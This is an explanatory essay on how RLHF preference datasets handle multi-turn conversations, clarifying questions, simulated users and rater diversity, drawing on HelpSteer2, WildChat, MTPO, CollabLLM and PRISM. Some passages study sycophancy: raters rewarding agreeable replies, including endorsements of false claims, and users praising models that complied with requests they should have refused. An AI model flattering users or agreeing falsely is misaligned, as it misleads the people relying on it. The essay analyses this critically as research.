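### The rewritten conversations in HelpSteer2

About 29% of HelpSteer2's prompts include earlier conversation. The user messages come from ShareGPT, but NVIDIA replaced the assistant's replies, so no user ever had these conversations. Wang and colleagues trained a 22-billion-parameter model to write the new replies, given all the user's messages, including later ones. It generated 16 candidates for each reply. Three other models ranked the candidates by how well they fitted the whole conversation, how likely they made the user's next message, and how helpful they were in general. The candidate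 with the best average rank went into the dataset.

In one example, a user asks how to calm an acquaintance who is about to resign, and then asks for a joke about people resigning. The filled-in first reply suggests trying humour. It reads well, but the later request for a joke influenced it, because the model was given that request before writing the reply. A reward model trained on such records learns from earlier replies that anticipate the user unusually well. If the user's next message is a complaint, the ranking criteria conflict, because a bad reply makes the complaint more likely but a good one scores higher for helpfulness.

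This doesn't invalidate the labels, because both candidates share the same odd context, and raters were instructed to judge how well the last reply handles it, even if the conversation begins with nonsense. But the dataset lacks evidence of how people respond to what an assistant really said. HelpSteer3-Preference has the same weakness, although the 17 models that produced its candidates also wrote the earlier replies.

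NVIDIA's selection also seems to have removed a lot of multi-turn data. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) analyzed about 88,000 ShareGPT conversations and found that only 27.7% ended after one exchange. In HelpSteer2, 71% of prompts are single-turn. The comparison is loose, because the two projects may have used different copies of ShareGPT and NVIDIA filtered its copy heavily, but the gap is large.

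### How long real conversations are

People who post conversations on ShareGPT may well choose the longer ones, so *WildChat* (2024), a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, is a better guide to ordinary use. Its conversations averaged 2.52 turns; about 41% had more than one turn and 3.7% had more than ten. The pattern looks similar in LMSYS-Chat-1M, an earlier release from Chatbot Arena's developers, where *ThoughtTrace* (2026) found that 67% of conversations were single exchanges.

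Those figures make single-turn data look fairly representative, but they count conversations, whereas a preference pair concerns a single reply. A hundred WildChat conversations contain about 252 replies, of which 152, or 60%, come after the first reply in their conversation. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) gives an average of two turns for LMSYS-Chat-1M, so half of its replies come after the first. By this measure, HH-RLHF has more context than real use, Community Alignment has about the right amount, HelpSteer2 has about half of what it should, and UltraFeedback has none.

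A dataset of opening messages also has no examples of how to respond when a user says the last answer was wrong. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, conversations in which the user gave feedback on a reply averaged 5.5 turns, and the feedback came at turn 3.1 on average. This doesn't prove that long conversations go worse, since they have more room for feedback.

WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M both date from the early years of ChatGPT. The conversations gathered for *ThoughtTrace* had a median of eight messages, or four turns, and the paper argues that use is moving towards longer work such as coding, research and planning. If this is right, 60% is too low for today.

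### Cost and agreement

The case for short comparisons is mostly practical, starting with how much a rater has to read. Take a four-turn conversation and count assistant replies:

- For a single-turn pair, the rater reads two replies and gives one label.
- For a final-turn pair from a conversation prepared in advance, the rater reads three earlier replies and two candidates, so five replies for one label.
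- For a whole-conversation pair, the rater reads eight replies for one label.

Whole conversations are also harder to compare, since one may be better at the start and the other at the end. Li and colleagues call human comparison of long conversations prohibitively expensive, but don't give a cost figure.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to live collection. A rater who picks a reply at each of four turns also reads eight replies but gives four labels, or two replies per label, as with single-turn pairs. The rater must write four messages, but that is one per label, the same as for raters who write their own single-turn prompts. So the amount of reading counts heavily against whole-conversation pairs, less against prepared final-turn pairs, and hardly at all against live collection, the method Anthropic and Meta used.

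There is also little sign that earlier conversation makes people disagree about the last reply. Wang and colleagues found about as much agreement in HelpSteer3-Preference, which averages 3.5 turns of context, as in a version of HelpSteer2 that averages 2.8, but this is weak evidence because filtering had raised agreement in both. Bai and colleagues offer a better test. Their reward models predicted workers' choices slightly more accurately at the first turn than at later turns, where accuracy was almost constant. If choices had become much noisier as conversations went on, accuracy should have kept falling. Neither result covers votes on whole conversations, where the defenders' point about agreement is still plausible.

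Developers can also add context without paying anyone. *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) puts synthetic turns before existing single-turn prompts. A language model writes earlier user messages to fit each prompt. Some are paraphrases, as if the user had asked before and disliked the answer, and others are related questions. Models then write the assistant's replies. The original prompt goes last, so a developer can keep any preference pair already attached to it.

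This takes little effort, but the last message was written as an opening message and makes sense alone, so it won't teach a model to work out what "the second one" refers to. The original label may also be wrong in the new context. For example, a long introductory answer could be the better reply to an opening message but tiresome after three versions of the same question. Defenders of single-turn data can also question whether even a little effort is worthwhile, given that *AIR* (2025) found only marginal gains from multi-turn contexts.

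### Choosing prompts in advance

A developer who starts from a fixed list of prompts controls what the dataset covers, whereas raters who chat freely will ask about whatever occurs to them. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA sorted its prompts into about 1,000 topics and sampled evenly from them. It then sampled evenly across five levels of complexity, except that it gave the hardest level double weight.

Researchers can also give the same fixed prompt to many people. In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much preferences differ on one question. In free conversation, this is possible only for the opening message, because by the second turn every rater is in a different conversation.

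But developers can fix a conversation in advance just as they can fix a prompt. HelpSteer3-Preference's raters all saw the same earlier turns when they judged a pair. For *InterMT* (2025), a dataset of conversations that mix text and images, developers used automated agents to expand seed questions into 52,600 multi-turn examples, about 42% of them with five or more turns. People then gave preferences on individual turns and on full conversations, so even judgments of a whole conversation don't require raters to hold it live.

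The drawback is less realism, since the rater is judging a conversation that someone else had or that never took place. Community Alignment is a compromise. Some opening messages were fixed, and raters wrote the other openings and every later message themselves. This gives overlap between raters on the fixed openings and makes the follow-ups natural, but the follow-ups don't overlap.

### Live models and stale conversations

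Live collection needs a model that answers while the rater waits. Anthropic's rejection-sampled model had to write several candidates for each reply, which made it slow enough that workers complained, and Anthropic raised their pay in response. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert lists the work of keeping models available among the obstacles to multi-turn collection. He also describes teams that, in the last weeks of a contract, have to keep collecting preferences on replies from models they no longer trust.

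A more serious difficulty is that conversations are harder to reuse than single-turn prompts when a developer trains a better model. The new model can answer an old single-turn prompt, and raters can compare its answers. But in an old conversation, the user's third message responds to the old model's second reply, which the new model might never have written. If the developer keeps the old replies as context, the new model is trained to continue from its predecessor's work. If the developer replaces them, the user's later messages predate the replies they appear to answer, as in HelpSteer2.

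Large developers have accepted this drawback. Meta collected new preference data for Llama 2 every week, and the conversations still averaged nearly four turns. A company that refreshes its data this often needs a running model whether raters send one message or four. The objection is stronger for a university group with one small budget. But such groups usually train on public datasets whose replies came from other people's models, and many still use HH-RLHF, whose replies date from 2022. They already accept stale replies, so accepting stale context as well is a smaller step.

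### Should the person who wrote the prompt judge the replies?

John Schulman worries that people favour replies that agree with what they have just written. This concern would remain even if live conversation cost nothing. The obvious remedy is to have someone else rate the replies, but Lambert points out that this makes multi-turn collection impractical, because the conversation can't continue until somebody has chosen a reply.

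The most relevant evidence comes from Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They took examples in which the user makes a claim, and had a language model grade each reply on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the user to explicitly agreeing. They then took the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points for HH-RLHF, 8.6 for Chatbot Arena and 1.5 for Community Alignment.

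The large gaps in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, where people judged replies to their own messages, are consistent with the worry. But Community Alignment's raters also wrote many of the opening messages and all the later ones, and its gap is close to zero, partly because the candidate replies were equally agreeable in 70% of comparisons. Excluding those ties, people picked the more agreeable reply 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. So judging replies to their own messages doesn't seem to be enough to make people strongly prefer agreement.

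The comparison supports no further conclusions, because the datasets differ in many other ways. Community Alignment drew on paid raters in five countries, covered more personal and moral topics, and mostly used candidate responses that one model had written to reflect diverse values. Agreement is also often the right response. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim, the gaps shrank to 2.3 points for HH-RLHF, 2.0 for Chatbot Arena and 0.1 for Community Alignment.

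One drawback of using a separate rater is that only the person who wrote the question knows what it was for. Someone who asks about a dripping tap can tell whether a reply fits their tap, while another rater has to guess and may favor whichever reply sounds more thorough.

Developers can separate writing from rating and still use multi-turn prompts. OpenAssistant separated writing from ranking without making anyone wait for the next message, and HelpSteer's raters judged other people's conversations. Either approach could supply pairs of final-turn replies without asking people to judge replies to their own messages.

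To test directly whether writing a prompt makes people favour replies that agree with them, researchers could show the same replies to the person who wrote the prompt and to someone who didn't. Community Alignment allows a rougher test, since raters wrote some of the opening messages themselves and others came from a fixed list. If writing the prompt has this effect, raters should favour agreement more when the opening message was their own.

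## The case for comparing whole conversations

Longer prompts would not satisfy people who want to compare whole conversations, because the two sides of almost every pair would still differ in only one reply. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) make a related complaint about training, that an assistant can earn a high reward at every turn and still leave the user with a poor result. In their example, a user wants an engaging article, and the assistant drafts a decent introduction and a decent conclusion that don't fit together.

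### What a shared context leaves out

In a final-turn pair, the earlier replies are identical on both sides. Suppose, for simplicity, that a reward model scores a four-turn conversation by adding up a score for each reply. The difference between the two sides is then:

(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄) − (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄′) = s₄ − s₄′

The first three scores cancel, so the pair provides no training signal for them. Real reward models don't add up separate scores, but the same problem applies because the earlier turns are identical in both conversations.

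In the conversation about the dripping tap, the assistant recommended a new cartridge, but the old one may only have had grit under its seal. If so, both sides of the pair already include an unnecessary cartridge by the fourth turn. A rater can choose the reply that recovers better from the mistake, or mark down a reply that contradicts earlier advice. Final-turn pairs can therefore teach some consistency and recovery, but they don't let the rater reward an assistant for checking the seal first.

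Live collection partly addresses this objection because the rater picks a reply at every turn. The recommendation to buy a cartridge was once a candidate and got its own label, but the rater gave that label before anyone knew how the repair would turn out. The stronger version of the argument is therefore that raters judge each reply before they can see its consequences.

### Guessing or asking

Timing matters most when the best reply is a question. Suppose a user asks for a letter to be translated into Portuguese without saying whether it is going to Brazil or Portugal, and the two are equally likely. If a correct translation is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, guessing has an expected value of 0.5. Asking first gets the translation right 95% of the time, but the user's lost time and annoyance reduce the value by 0.2, so asking has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75.

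A rater who sees only the first replies must compare a finished translation with a question, and may well prefer the translation. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why assistants so often assume one meaning of an ambiguous request. Anthropic's worked example about the dog and the cat also discouraged questions by marking down a reply for asking about the pets.

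Showing the rater both finished conversations helps less than one might expect:

| What happens | Probability | Value of guessing | Value of asking | Better conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess right, asking works | 47.5% | 1 | 0.8 | Guessing |
| Guess right, asking fails | 2.5% | 1 | −0.2 | Guessing |
| Guess wrong, asking works | 47.5% | 0 | 0.8 | Asking |
| Guess wrong, asking fails | 2.5% | 0 | −0.2 | Guessing |

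If raters always vote for the better conversation, guessing wins 52.5% of the votes, even though asking is worth 50% more on average. When guessing wins, it is usually by 0.2, whereas asking wins by 0.8, but a vote doesn't record the margin. Developers could fix this by using the strength of each preference. If they dropped mild preferences, as Meta did for Llama 3, 95% of the remaining labels would favour asking. They could also average over many users before deciding which reply is better.

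### Labelling a question by its result

Zhang and colleagues took the averaging route. They used short factual questions that several people had answered, sometimes differently because they understood the question differently. For each question, the procedure was:

1. A model proposes several clarifying questions and a direct answer.
2. A program plays one user for each answer that people had given, and replies to each clarifying question as that user would.
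3. The model gives its final answer to each simulated user.
4. Each first reply gets a score, which is the share of users who ended up with the answer they wanted. The higher-scoring reply becomes the chosen one.

If a clarifying question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins, so that the model doesn't learn to ask needlessly.

To test these labels, Zhang and colleagues trained models that always ask a question first and scored them with F1, which rewards finding all the right answers and penalises wrong ones. Llama 3 scored 31.5 after SFT. DPO then raised the score to 36.5 with labels based on the final answers, but lowered it to 30.9 with labels from a reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences. Single-turn labels helped Llama 2, raising its score from 25.9 to 28.3, but labels based on the final answers raised it to 32.8.

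That experiment tested which question to ask, but deciding whether to ask one proved harder. A version of Llama 2 that could either ask or answer scored only 24.3. Its decisions matched people's judgments of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random decisions. It did somewhat better at recognising questions it could already answer correctly.

### Preferences between complete conversations

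Shani and colleagues go further and drop per-reply labels altogether. They start from the probability that a judge prefers one finished conversation to another with the same opening. Averaging over many conversations gives the probability that one model beats another. The best model is then the one whose worst match-up is as good as possible:

best model = the π that maximises [ the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′) ]

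Every model ties with itself, so no model's win rate in its worst match-up can be above 50%, and the best model reaches exactly 50%. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, where neither side gains by switching strategy. Unlike Bradley and Terry's scores, this definition still works when preferences run in a circle. If three styles beat one another in a circle by equal margins, a model that uses each a third of the time doesn't lose to any of them on average.

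Adding up per-turn preferences would not give the same result as comparing whole conversations. Shani and colleagues mention a seller whose very high opening price looks like a bad move until the buyer agrees to pay more than planned. Per-turn choices also compare only replies with the same history, so they can't show that a different opening would have led to a better conversation. But the objective still depends only on which conversation wins, not by how much. If raters always voted for the better conversation, it would favour guessing in the Portuguese example.

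Their algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), repeats four steps:

1. The current model holds two conversations from the same opening with a simulated user.
2. A preference model, trained beforehand on labelled pairs of conversations, estimates how likely each is to beat the other.
3. Another network estimates the chance of winning from each point in a conversation. A reply gets credit if it led to a better result than this network expected.
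4. Training makes the credited replies more likely, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

In the idealised version, the update for each reply is:

new probability ∝ π₀^(αη) × π^(1 − αη) × exp(ηQ)

Here π₀ is the reply's probability under the starting model and π is its current probability. The constant η sets the size of the step, and α sets how strongly the update limits drift from the starting model. Q is the chance that a conversation continued from this reply beats one that the current model generates from the opening, minus the drift penalty. A reply is therefore compared with conversations that never reached this point. With η at 1, a reply with a Q of 0.7 gains about 22% relative to a reply with a Q of 0.5. Shani and colleagues prove that the idealised version converges on the equilibrium, but they used an approximation of it on language models.

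The main test of MTPO was a simulated lesson. A teacher model had to teach a topic to a student model with a preferred learning style, such as discussion or hands-on work, without being told the style. Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the preferences between lessons and later judged the results, so the experiment measured how well each method learned Gemini's preferences. In 95% of comparisons, Gemini preferred the lessons of the best MTPO model, with 3 billion parameters, to those of a model trained on per-turn preferences. With 770 million parameters, the figure was 72%.

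Some of this advantage came from MTPO's objective, but comparing whole conversations helped even without it. An ordinary reward model trained on whole lessons beat the per-turn method 82% of the time at the larger size but only 55% at the smaller one.

In a second test, a model played a car dealer trying to sell at the highest price. MTPO learned from stored preferences between conversations and averaged 58.6, about the same as a model trained directly on the sale price (58.4). An ordinary reward model trained on preferences reached 53.2. Which conversation is labeled better depends on whose result counts, and the customer would presumably have preferred the one with the lower price.

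Neither test involved people, and the models were tiny by current standards. The results support the idea that whole-conversation labels contain information that per-turn labels miss, at least when the judge is consistent and conversations are easy to produce.

### Choosing during the conversation or after it

The cheapest way to get multi-turn preferences from people is live collection, as in PRISM and Community Alignment. According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), PRISM's labels show how strongly a user preferred one candidate to another, while Community Alignment's don't rank the losing candidates. PRISM also collects written comments on the whole conversation. A comment might reveal that the assistant kept repeating itself, but there is no second conversation to compare with the first.

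The alternative is to have people judge a conversation once it is over, as visitors to compar:IA and some chatbot evaluators do. For *EthicMind* (2026), people read pairs of finished conversations from different systems and picked the one they preferred overall or declared a tie, and the majority decided. These votes were collected for evaluation, but they could also serve as whole-conversation preference pairs.

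Neither judging a conversation at every turn nor judging it at the end is always better. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) compared several ways of having people evaluate chatbots and found that each failed in some cases. Judging every turn was good at picking up small differences and changes during a conversation, while judging at the end could better capture overall quality, which depends on more than the quality of each turn.

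### Reading users' reactions

Real conversations already contain some evidence of how well they went, because users complain, rephrase or say thank you. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) turned these reactions into preference pairs in *WildFeedback*. They took about 148,000 multi-turn conversations from WildChat and had GPT-4 look for nine signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision. About 12.8% of the conversations contained at least one sign. GPT-4's labels agreed fairly well with human experts' on satisfaction (a kappa of 0.69) and less well on dissatisfaction (0.50).

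When a reply dissatisfied a user, it became the rejected reply. GPT-4 then summarised what the user wanted and used that summary to write the chosen reply. In another version of the dataset, the model being trained wrote both replies but was given the summary for only one of them. The dataset has 20,281 examples, and its prompts average 929 tokens, about five times as long as those in HH-RLHF.

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on WildFeedback and compared them with models trained on new replies to UltraFeedback's prompts. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction-following adjusted for length, Phi 3 won 34.9% of comparisons after training on WildFeedback, 32.5% after training on UltraFeedback and 24.3% with no further training. WildFeedback had a similar advantage with Llama 3. Qwen 2 did slightly worse with WildFeedback than with UltraFeedback when GPT-4 wrote the replies, but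 better when Qwen 2 wrote them itself. On test cases from WildChat in which users had been dissatisfied, GPT-4 preferred the Llama 3 model trained on WildFeedback 45.5% of the time and the one trained on UltraFeedback 38.8% of the time. The gap was wider when GPT-4 also saw a summary of what the users wanted.

These are still final-turn pairs, although their labels depend on what happened next. The chosen reply also has an unfair advantage, because GPT-4 wrote it after reading the complaint. If the user who wanted a Portuguese translation says that the letter is going to Lisbon, the chosen reply will be in European Portuguese. A model trained on this pair learns to make a different guess instead of learning to ask which variety of Portuguese the user wants.

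Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found signs of a similar problem. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite replies that users had complained about, either with the complaint in view or from scratch, and trained two 7-billion-parameter models to imitate the results. On WildChat data, showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint raised one trained model's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-turn questions, from 6.38 to 6.86. But on WildBench, which has longer and harder questions, it lowered that model's score from 28.0 to 23.4 and the other's from 51.7 to 31.8. One of their explanations is that guessing at unspoken wishes makes a model follow clear instructions less closely.

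Users' reactions are also an unreliable guide to quality. Liu, Zhang and Choi noticed that people often praise a model for complying with a request it should have refused. *WildReward* (2026) reports the opposite case, where a user complains about a correct refusal. Even the frequency of reactions is uncertain. An AI classifier used for *WildReward* found negative feedback in 17% of follow-up messages in WildChat. Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of later messages, but they counted any rephrased request as negative feedback and took many of the conversations from an earlier collection of feedback examples.

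### People rating turns and conversations

*InterMT* includes human ratings of both single turns and whole conversations, so the two can be compared. Automated agents generated the conversations, which contain text and pictures. For each seed question, the agents proposed about ten follow-up questions at every turn and kept one to three. They then sampled more than ten answers to each and kept two to four, which produced a branching tree of conversations, as in OpenAssistant. Thirty full-time workers rated each turn on four qualities, such as the clarity of the text, and each conversation on five, such as awareness of context, producing 32,459 sets of ratings.

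Several findings weaken the case for whole-conversation labels. Models that learned from turn-level ratings captured human preferences better than models that learned from conversation-level ratings, which often missed finer distinctions. AI judges agreed with people about 60% of the time on single turns and markedly less on whole conversations. In *InterMT*'s test of leading 2025 models, the best one picked the better of two conversations only 54.9% of the time, though it did no better on single turns. The test also involved judging pictures, so results might be better on text alone. However, judge models trained on more turns became better at predicting people's preferences in later turns, although the gains shrank for turns further ahead.

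### Conversations made worse on purpose

MUSIC removes the human rater and creates pairs in which one conversation should be worse by design. It starts from Skywork-Reward's pairs, most of which are single-turn and the rest final-turn. The procedure for each new pair is:

1. Pick an existing conversation of at most five turns, cut it off after a randomly chosen turn, and make two copies.
2. Have a language model play the user and write the next message in each copy.
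3. In the chosen copy, have a language model reply normally.
4. In the rejected copy, tell the model to invent an instruction that is closely related to the user's message but different, and to write a good answer to *that*. Keep the answer and throw the invented instruction away.
5. Go back to step 2 and continue for up to five turns.

If the user asks how to store fresh basil, for example, the rejected reply might competently explain how to grow it. Each copy has its own simulated user, so the user's messages diverge as well. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was used for every role. Li and colleagues trained a reward model on about 31,000 of these pairs and 73,000 ordinary ones. Gemini then judged this model to be better at steering conversations.

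The pairs in MUSIC differ over several turns, but nearly always because one assistant keeps answering a slightly wrong question. A reward model could often identify the worse conversation from any single turn, or from a simulated user who keeps repeating a request, without learning to judge whether a question was well timed or whether the assistant kept an earlier promise. MUSIC shows that developers can produce multi-turn contrasts cheaply, but not quite the kind that would justify comparing whole conversations.

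### One label for many replies

A whole-conversation label also doesn't show which reply made the difference. The obvious way to extend DPO to whole conversations is to add up the log ratios for all the assistant's replies in each one. Training would then make every reply in the losing conversation less likely. The assistant that began with five possible causes of the drip may have lost because of that list, but training would also make its excellent explanation of the shut-off valve less likely. Over enough pairs such errors should average out, since good explanations will appear more often in winning conversations. But this takes many labels, and labeling whole conversations costs more than labeling single replies.

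Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by changing one reply at a time. CollabLLM keeps the history fixed, samples different next replies, and simulates a few turns after each. It then scores how well the conversation went:

score = success at the task − a penalty for length + an AI judge's rating of engagement

The penalty is based on the number of tokens the user has to read and write, and it serves the same purpose as the 0.2 in the Portuguese example. The reply with the higher average score becomes the chosen reply. The two sides of the resulting pair differ in one reply, and the label reflects that reply's consequences, much as in the experiment on clarifying questions.

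Shani and colleagues tried a similar method as a baseline, with less success. They continued the lesson from each of two candidate replies and labelled the replies by which lesson turned out better. A model trained on these labels did about as well as one trained on judgments of the replies alone, and lost to the best MTPO model 63% of the time. The researchers suspect that the labels become outdated because a reply's consequences depend on how the model continues, and the model changes during training. This suggests that developers who label replies by their results need to update the labels often.

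### Users who are too easy to please

Frequent refreshing is practical only with simulated users, and nearly all the experiments above depend on them. *SimulatorArena* (2025) noted that no benchmark systematically tested whether simulators could substitute for people. Two studies from early 2026, both using simulated customer-service tasks, give reasons for caution.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people, who worked through 165 tasks with AI agents, with 31 language models playing the same users. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote too much alike, and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulation made agents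 look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. It was least accurate for speakers of African American and Indian English.

These errors particularly affect the argument about clarifying questions. A simulated user answers every such question patiently, and in Zhang and colleagues' evaluation it even had access to the answer it was supposed to want. Suppose that real people who want a Portuguese translation find the question more annoying, which subtracts 0.3 from the value of asking, and that some reply vaguely or not at all, so the assistant succeeds only 70% of the time. Asking is then worth 0.4, which is less than guessing, but a model trained on the simulated users would still ask.

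The most reassuring evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who trained CollabLLM on simulated users and then tested it on people. They had 201 Mechanical Turk workers write documents with either CollabLLM or an assistant without this training. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%, so its questions seem to have been worth answering. However, document writing favours an assistant that asks questions, because the writer usually has preferences about tone and content that the assistant can't otherwise know.

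## The view that raters and candidate answers matter more than turns

A preference dataset records only the choices its raters made between the replies they were shown, so some researchers think longer conversations would not fix its main defects. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular one. A religious rater can't express that preference if the model writes only secular replies, and a religious reply will usually lose if nearly all the raters are secular.

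### PRISM and the people behind the choices

Most preference datasets include little information about who made each choice. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues linked every rating to a profile of the rater in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a site for finding paid research participants. Participants first answered questions about their background, their values and how they wanted an AI model to behave. Nearly 1,400 of them then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

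PRISM asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community or country. Up to four models answered the opening message. Participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and had no rules about what made a reply good. To keep length from swaying the ratings, the researchers told the models to use at most 50 words, so PRISM's replies are much shorter than those people usually get from a chatbot.

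Separate samples for the United States and the United Kingdom roughly match each country's census on age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest of the world, the researchers ran 33 country-specific studies so that Europeans and North Americans wouldn't fill most of the places. The full sample still leans white, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English.

### What changes when the raters change

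Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to study how much the choice of raters matters, and first looked at whether people's identities predict the topics they raise. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and older people asked more about elections and travel. But most of the links they tested were not statistically significant, and people with different backgrounds often asked the same thing. For example, one cluster of nearly identical questions about whether God exists came from seven religious and seven non-religious people.

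Rankings of the models also depended on who was rating. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, a Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this is probably chance, since random groups of 100 people also produced quite different rankings. Rankings also varied by topic. Zephyr, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects but not in unguided conversations.

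The most direct test treated the raters as a panel with the power to choose a model for everyone. The researchers drew a panel, found the model it rated highest, and measured how much the wider population liked that model. They repeated this many times with different kinds of panel. In the US data:

- Larger representative panels were less likely than smaller ones to pick a model that people disliked.
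- Panels of 100 men chose worse for the population than representative panels of 100.
- Panels of 100 white people chose *better* for the population on average than representative panels, but worse for people who weren't white.

An average can therefore improve while a minority does worse. Even the most popular model was the favourite only 45% of the time when shown beside three others, so researchers could not have found one model that suited most people, whichever panel they chose.

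### Whether models learn the difference

Other evidence comes from training models rather than choosing among finished ones. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of training on ratings from different groups. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated the replies that a model without safety training gave to prompts about gender. Men rated the replies as 18% less toxic than women did. The researchers then fine-tuned seven models on each group's ratings and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by about 3.5 percentage points. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives', or white people's instead of Black people's, raised emotional awareness by almost 5 points.

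These effects are real but modest, and people within each group disagreed a great deal. Agreement about toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44 on a measure similar to kappa. How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more than whose ratings they used. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than taking a majority vote, which loses the information that some people strongly objected. Having more training examples can't fully explain the difference, because averaging the ratings worked nearly as well, even though it leaves only one label per reply, as a majority vote does.

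In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tried to make PRISM's raters more representative by using the kind of lottery that selects citizens' assemblies. From 1,394 raters, they drew a panel of 145 that roughly matched US adults on seven characteristics, including age, religion and education. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on the panel's choices and another on all the raters' choices. GPT-5.2 compared the two models on questions about 75 principles, which came from an earlier project in which about 1,000 US adults proposed and voted on rules for AI. It chose the panel's model 61.8% of the time.

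A second version of the experiment makes it doubtful that representativeness explains this result. It kept everyone's choices but weighted each rater by their chance of being on the panel. If Lᵢ is the average training loss on rater i's choices and qᵢ is that rater's chance of selection, then:

average loss over all possible panels = (q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + … + qₙLₙ) / 145

The weighted version minimises exactly this, so it is as representative as the lottery. Yet it beat the model trained on everyone's unweighted choices only 52% of the time. Most of the panel's advantage must therefore come from something other than representativeness, perhaps the particular 145 people drawn. Repetition may also contribute, because training for the same number of steps meant about 20 passes over the panel's data and two over the full dataset. Sana and colleagues found the same ranking after shortening the panel's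 training, so repetition can't be the whole explanation. The panel was also less American than it sounds, since only 56 of its 145 members came from the US part of PRISM.

### How much a rater's background explains

Researchers disagree about how well demographics predict a person's choices. Orlikowski and colleagues concluded in 2023 that demographics couldn't explain how people label toxic content. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) used the same data and reached the opposite conclusion by combining several characteristics instead of taking one at a time. If the later finding is right, balancing a panel on age, gender and ethnicity separately could still miss important differences, such as those between older and younger women of the same ethnicity.

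A more basic objection is that some ratings may not express a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point to decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or made up an opinion on the spot. When they removed highly inconsistent raters from RLHF data, the majority view on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A larger or more varied panel doesn't fix this if its members are guessing. But filtering can also remove people who are inconsistent because they find a question hard.

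Whether a panel of raters should be representative depends on what the raters are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles. If raters only extend the developer's judgment to more examples, their demographics don't matter. If they provide evidence the developer lacks, a varied panel helps when different people know different things. Representing the public matters in itself only if raters have some authority to decide how the model behaves. A rater's role can depend on the task, since checking whether code runs is different from judging a reply about abortion.

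### What people chose and what models wrote

Even representative raters can choose only between the replies they see. Meta's researchers built Community Alignment to address this problem, starting with a survey of how far people's preferences differ from what models usually write.

They used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study:

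- **Traditional or secular-rational:** religion, family ties, authority and national pride at one end; reason, individual choice and acceptance of social change at the other.
- **Survival or self-expression:** economic and physical security at one end; personal autonomy, tolerance and a say in decisions at the other.

The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help with talking to their mother. Every prompt had four short replies, all written by Llama 3.3. Llama wrote one without any instruction about values, and the researchers picked the other three to represent the two ends of a dimension of values and a balanced position. About 70% of the prompts concerned Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions.

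A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. Averaging these scores gave each person a position on both dimensions. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely, and GPT-4o placed each answer relative to the balanced reply. People's positions spread widely around the middle in every country and varied much more within countries than between them. Nearly all of the models' English answers leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values.

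The paper's main result is that the models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preference scores. The researchers counted a person as matched if they scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions. The other 59% scored below every model on at least one dimension. This doesn't mean that people would reject 59% of the models' answers. The method also counts someone at the extreme secular end as matched, even if every model is much closer to the middle.

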